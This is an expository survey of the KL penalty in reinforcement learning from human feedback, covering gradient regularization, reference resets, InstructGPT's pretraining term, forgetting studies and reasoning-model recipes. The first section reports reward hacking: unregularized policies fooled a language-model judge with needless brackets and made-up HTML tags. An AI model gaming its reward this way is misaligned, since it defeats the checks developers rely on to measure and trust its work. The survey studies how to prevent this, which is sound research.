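Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested the KL penalty against an alternative in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They suspected that policies exploit sharp peaks of the reward, where a small change in the output changes the score a lot. Their method steers the policy toward flatter regions by penalizing the size of the training gradient. It does not limit how far the policy can move from the reference. They trained Qwen 2.5 models on general instructions with a learned reward model, and on grade-school math problems with either a language model or a fixed rule checking the answers. The figures are win rates against reference answers for instructions and accuracy for math, all in percent.

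| Source of reward | Model size | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 0.5B | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Learned reward model | 1.5B | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Learned reward model | 3B | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Language model as judge | 0.5B | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Language model as judge | 1.5B | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
| Fixed rule | 0.5B | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
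| Fixed rule | 1.5B | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

Gradient regularization performed best in every case, but the comparison between the first two methods is more informative about the penalty. When the policy could fool the reward, the penalty always helped, and in one case the model was useless without it. Without regularization, models learned to confuse the judge with unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags. When the reward came from a fixed rule, there was less to exploit, and the penalty didn't help and sometimes clearly hurt performance.

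The results for the learned reward model are also evidence that the penalty is not strictly equivalent to early stopping. Ackermann and colleagues stopped all of those runs early, based on the win rate during training, and the penalty still added 4 to 9 percentage points. The models are small, and another language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, judged the outputs on that task, but this is the best evidence here for keeping the penalty if nothing better replaces it.

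### What the penalty lets a policy forget

A policy can also deteriorate when its reward is correct. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on math problems with checkable answers. Its reward on the training problems kept rising, while its accuracy on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose and then fell. They then resumed training from the best checkpoint, using it as the reference, with different penalties. Coefficients of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the decline. A coefficient of 1.0 prevented it, but the model also stopped improving.

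Huang and colleagues trace the failure to the direction of the divergence, which penalizes a policy only slightly for dropping outputs that the reference would produce. When they measured both directions, a larger β sharply reduced the divergence in the penalized direction, but the reverse divergence, which is sensitive to dropped solutions, fell much more slowly. The model had narrowed to a few shortcuts that worked on the training problems. This weakens the 2020 paper's first reason for the penalty, at least for reasoning tasks, because at ordinary strengths the penalty did not keep the policy from collapsing onto a few modes. To fix this, they included a correct answer sampled from the reference with each group of training samples and optimized a mixture of the policy and the reference. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 37.1% to 43.0%.

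### Moving the reference

Both 2026 experiments also tested resetting the reference, which means periodically replacing it with the current policy during training. Huang and colleagues found that resets every 80, 120 or 160 steps all led to higher accuracy than a fixed reference. Ackermann and colleagues tested resets on the 2020 task of summarizing Reddit posts, using a large reward model instead of human judges. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the win rate against the reference summaries rose from 62.2% with a fixed reference to 78.1% with resets. Resets also clearly improved the win rate for two of the other three models. For the remaining model, the win rates were nearly equal, at 82.5% with a fixed reference and 82.0% with resets.

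In theory, resetting the reference is equivalent to weakening the penalty. If the optimum for a given β becomes the new reference, each round reweights the reference by e^(r/β). After i rounds, the original reference has been reweighted by e^(i·r/β), which gives the optimum for a coefficient of β/i. But when Ackermann and colleagues lowered β for the 1-billion-parameter model instead, no value worked as well as the resets. They attribute the difference to the path that training takes. Within each round, once the reward has leveled off, the gradients shrink and the policy settles in a flatter region, where they found the reward model to be more accurate.

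Resetting the reference model removes the limit on total drift, since each new reference may be further from the original model. On the instruction task with a learned reward model, the fixed reference had a higher win rate than resets for the 3-billion-parameter model (52.8% against 49.2%), and the two methods were within a percentage point of each other at the smaller sizes.

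## InstructGPT (2022): the penalty combined with pretraining data

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the recipe from summarization to the prompts customers typed into OpenAI's GPT-3 service, including requests for stories, answers, ideas and rewrites. About 40 contractors supplied the human data. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers to 13,000 prompts, then trained a reward model of 6 billion parameters on rankings of four to nine outputs for each of 33,000 prompts. Finally, they ran PPO on 31,000 customer prompts, with policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Labelers preferred the largest of the resulting InstructGPT models to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons.

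The penalty has the same form as in 2020, with β fixed at 0.02 rather than adjusted by a controller as in 2019. The paper gives one reason for the penalty, "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model", and does not repeat the earlier arguments about entropy and task definition. At this β, one point of reward offsets 50 nats of divergence, compared with 20 nats in the summarization work. Responses could also be up to 1,000 tokens long, instead of 48.

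The reference was a different model from the SFT baseline in the paper's comparisons. The baseline had trained on the example answers for 16 epochs (passes over the data). The reference, which was also PPO's starting point, had trained for two, with 10% pretraining data mixed in. This gave the model's general abilities some protection before reinforcement learning began.

Ouyang and colleagues also collected human ratings for models trained with different values of β, including zero. The 2020 paper had no human ratings for a run without a penalty. Ratings were poor at β = 0 and β = 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. This held even when PPO training included pretraining text, so the penalty was still needed. The test does not show whether the run at β = 0 would have done as well as the others if it had stopped earlier, as Gao and colleagues' results would suggest.

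### The alignment tax

Labelers liked the PPO models, but the models did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues call this decline an "alignment tax" and worry that it gives people a reason to use unaligned but more capable models. The table shows their results for 175-billion-parameter models, with a few solved examples in each prompt. SQuADv2 contains questions about passages, including some that the passages do not answer, and DROP contains questions that require counting or comparing figures in a passage. PPO-ptx is the variant that adds pretraining text.

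| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1, overlap with the correct answer) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC, questions in a dialogue (F1) | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French to English (BLEU, overlap with a human translation) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a continuation (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
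| RTE, judging whether a statement follows (% correct) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |
| SST, classifying sentiment (% correct) | 94.4 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 93.8 |

The PPO model's scores fell most on tasks where it had to write the answer itself. On the last three tasks, where the evaluation compares the probabilities of fixed choices, its scores fell little or improved. Part of the drop may therefore come from a change in how the model answers, since a full sentence gets a lower F1 score than a two-word answer even if both are right. The paper does not test this explanation, and the pattern is less clear in the smaller models.

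This loss differs from the gibberish of 2019, though both are called "catastrophic forgetting". Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, use the term for what can happen without a penalty, such as when a model trained to avoid toxic text produces a single nonsensical but harmless sequence. InstructGPT's PPO models had the penalty and wrote answers that people preferred, but they still lost other skills.

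### Pretraining text in the objective

PPO-ptx adds a term to the objective:

average over RL prompts x and outputs y of [r(x, y) − β log (π(y|x) / π^SFT(y|x))] + γ · average over pretraining text z of [log π(z)].

The first average is of the penalized reward, over the policy's responses to customer prompts. The second is of the log-probability that the policy assigns to text from GPT-3's original training data, the quantity that pretraining maximizes. The coefficient γ, which weights this second term, is 27.8 for PPO-ptx and zero for plain PPO.

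For each minibatch of 64 responses, training computes the PPO gradient and then the gradient on pretraining text. It multiplies the pretraining gradient by γ, adds it to the PPO gradient and updates the model with the sum. Training uses eight pretraining examples per response, or 512 per minibatch and about two million over the full run of 256,000 responses.

γ sets the weight of the pretraining gradient, and the number of pretraining examples per response determines how accurately each batch estimates that gradient. With four examples per response, the model often became steadily worse at predicting pretraining text during the run. With 32, it received better human ratings in preliminary tests, but training took several times as long. Eight was a compromise that still doubled the training time. The pretraining term also made training more stable. Without it, every run of the two smaller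 models with a learning rate above about 8 × 10⁻⁶ diverged.

### Pretraining data or a larger β

Ouyang and colleagues compared mixing in pretraining data with a simpler remedy, a stronger KL penalty, on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. With the pretraining coefficient γ at 20 or more, the regressions on SQuADv2 and DROP disappeared. Reward fell as γ rose, but only slightly at suitable values, and 27.8 worked for all three model sizes. They then set γ to zero and raised the KL coefficient β as far as 2.0, a hundred times the default. Reward dropped sharply, and neither benchmark fully recovered.

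The runs with a larger β used the pretrained GPT model as the reference, since the researchers were trying to recover its benchmark scores. Results were similar with the SFT model as the reference. The comparison covers only one model size and two benchmarks, the same two the researchers used to choose γ. But in the 175-billion-parameter model, adding pretraining text also recovered much of the lost translation performance and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's.

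PPO-ptx did not remove the alignment tax entirely. The paper reports that it still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, SQuADv2 and translation. At the largest size, the paper's figures show a gap on SQuADv2 only when the prompt contains no solved examples (59.9 for PPO-ptx, 64.3 for GPT-3). Without examples, PPO-ptx recovered little of the loss on DROP: GPT-3 scored 27.5, the SFT baseline 15.8, PPO 13.1 and PPO-ptx 15.2. The low SFT score suggests that most of this loss came from imitating the contractors' answers, before any reinforcement learning. When the researchers doubled the length of PPO-ptx training for the smallest model, its scores on SQuADv2 and DROP fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below them.

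Adding pretraining text barely changed labelers' preferences but reduced truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, an automatic scorer rated 75% of the largest PPO model's answers both true and informative, compared with 69% for PPO-ptx. For the smallest model, the figures were 52% with PPO and 29% with PPO-ptx. Ouyang and colleagues warn that training on pretraining data may make undesirable behavior more likely if the data contains it.

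### Where the two terms apply

The paper concludes that the pretraining data is critical for keeping the original model's capabilities, but it does not explain why the penalty cannot preserve them. Perhaps this is because the penalty is computed only on the policy's own responses to the prompts used in reinforcement learning. About 96% of InstructGPT's data was in English, and about 57% of its prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming. A policy could match the reference model exactly on such prompts, and so incur no penalty, while translating French worse than before. The pretraining term acts directly on a much wider range of text.

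The results with a larger β fit this reading. At β = 2, one extra point of reward makes an output only about 1.6 times as likely (e^0.5) relative to the reference. The best policy on customer prompts would therefore be close to GPT-3, but the lost skills did not fully return. Either PPO did not reach that policy, or matching GPT-3 on customer prompts was not enough to restore its behavior on other inputs.

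The two terms also differ in direction. If D is the distribution of pretraining text and H(D) its entropy, which training cannot change, then

average of log π(z) over D = −H(D) − KL(D‖π).

Raising this average reduces the divergence from the data to the policy. Divergence in this direction gives a large penalty when the policy comes to assign very little probability to text that occurs in the data, as Lambert explains for supervised fine-tuning, which has the same form. The reference penalty uses the opposite direction and does not have this effect. The 2022 experiments changed the text and the direction together, so they cannot show which change mattered more.

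*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence that the effect of a KL penalty depends on the text used to measure it. In fine-tuning experiments, a KL penalty measured on earlier data prevented forgetting better than ordinary next-token training on that data. A KL penalty can therefore protect old skills if it is measured on text where the model uses them. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) likewise notes that KL terms computed on the current task do not guarantee that a reasoning model keeps its broader knowledge. It finds that open reasoning models have become worse at basic skills such as perception.

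### Later evidence on forgetting

Other work complicates this account. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on math, science questions and tool use, rewarding only success and using no KL penalty. Its scores on unrelated benchmarks stayed nearly the same, while supervised fine-tuning to the same level on the new task caused substantial losses. Forgetting followed the KL divergence from the original model, measured only on the new task. A quadratic function of this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in language models.

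If divergence on the new task predicts losses elsewhere, measuring it only on the new task misses less than the interpretation above implies. The direction of the divergence also seems to matter little. Shenfeld and colleagues got their best predictions from KL(π₀‖π), where π₀ is the original model, but in the image classifier the direction used in RLHF did almost as well, at 93%. They also trained the classifier on labels chosen to minimize the divergence, and it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. This is good evidence of a causal link, but only in a toy problem, and they have no explanation of the mechanism.

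In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found a looser relationship in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters, with a correlation of 0.52. A small Llama model trained on general-knowledge questions lost 34.6 points on other tasks at a divergence of 39 nats, but only 28.9 points at 48 nats. They also tested the penalty directly with GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each answer against others to the same prompt. Setting β to 0.05 instead of zero made little difference to forgetting, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions.

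Chen and colleagues attribute the protection to training on the model's own current outputs. Even supervised fine-tuning caused much less forgetting when they regenerated its training answers from the latest model at the start of each epoch. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, likewise report that reinforcement learning left general capabilities essentially unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning degraded them. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that in a 3-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning preserved more of the original circuits but learned more slowly.

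InstructGPT's PPO model also trained on its own outputs, however, and lost 18 points on SQuADv2. One likely reason for the difference is the reward. Shenfeld's and Chen's teams rewarded correct answers, which a capable model already produces some of the time, whereas InstructGPT's reward model favored a particular way of responding to customers. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, a model trained with reinforcement learning also began to forget when the new behavior was far from its original behavior. The interpretation therefore holds in a weaker form, in which a penalty on one set of prompts does not guarantee that other skills survive, though they often do.

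This also helps explain why adding pretraining text helps less in newer experiments. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) tested it in eight configurations of reinforcement learning for reasoning. The models predicted unseen pretraining text better in all eight. Their average on general benchmarks rose in seven, but it never changed by as much as 0.7 percentage points. Accuracy on the reasoning tasks usually fell.

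### What became of the recipe

Few developers outside the company that trained a model have its pretraining data, so *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) computes the extra term on the supervised fine-tuning data instead. This version helps the model retain what it learned from the example answers, but not from the wide range of text that made the original term useful. Lambert groups the pretraining term with other additions that developers make to stabilize one setup and mostly drop in the next generation of models.

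The reference penalty lasted longer and remained the default where the reward is a learned model. It also persists as the β parameter in direct alignment algorithms, which train on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Lambert describes these algorithms as having their own way of regularizing KL divergence.

Some developers of reasoning models dropped the KL penalty in 2025. DAPO, a recipe for training on math problems with answers checked by rules, argued that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn to write long chains of reasoning. Open-Reasoner-Zero used ordinary PPO with no KL term and found that accuracy and answer length still kept rising. According to Lambert, by 2026 GLM-5's developers had removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", and the Kimi models used neither a penalty nor a reference model. In Lambert's work on agents that operate a computer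 terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe set β to zero.

A checkable reward changes the case for the KL penalty, partly because a correct checker, unlike a learned reward model, still accepts a right answer reached by an unfamiliar kind of solution. It is then much less important to keep the policy where the reward is valid, which was the penalty's main purpose in InstructGPT. The checking rule must still be hard to cheat, and, as Huang and colleagues found, a correct reward doesn't stop a model from narrowing to a few solutions.

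A right-or-wrong reward also has a maximum, so a policy that is always correct gains no more reward by moving further from the reference. Suppose the reference answers a problem correctly with probability p. The nearest policy that is always correct keeps only the correct answers, in their original proportions, and its divergence from the reference is log(1/p). That is 1.4 nats if p is 1/4 and 4.6 nats if p is 1/100. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, reinforcement learning without a penalty converges to the nearest always-correct policy that the model can represent. By contrast, a learned score can keep rising, as it did for the 2020 policy that ended 250 nats from its reference.

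With a reference that is sometimes wrong, the usual penalty also keeps the best policy from being always correct, as *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves. For a reward of 1 or 0, the penalty's closed-form optimum gives

odds of a correct answer = p/(1 − p) · e^(1/β).

If p is 0.01, the best policy is right about 60% of the time at β = 0.2, but wrong less than once in a million answers at β = 0.05. So at common settings, the penalty probably does more harm by slowing learning than by worsening the optimum. The paper's alternative penalizes only changes in the relative probabilities of correct answers, so the model can stop giving wrong answers without being penalized.

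Another form of regularization has since returned in training for tool use. Lambert reports that training on tasks with 20 or more turns becomes unstable mainly because the policy being updated differs from the one that generated the samples. Newer methods therefore ignore tokens for which the two policies differ too much. This limits the same kind of drift as PPO's clipping and requires no fixed reference.
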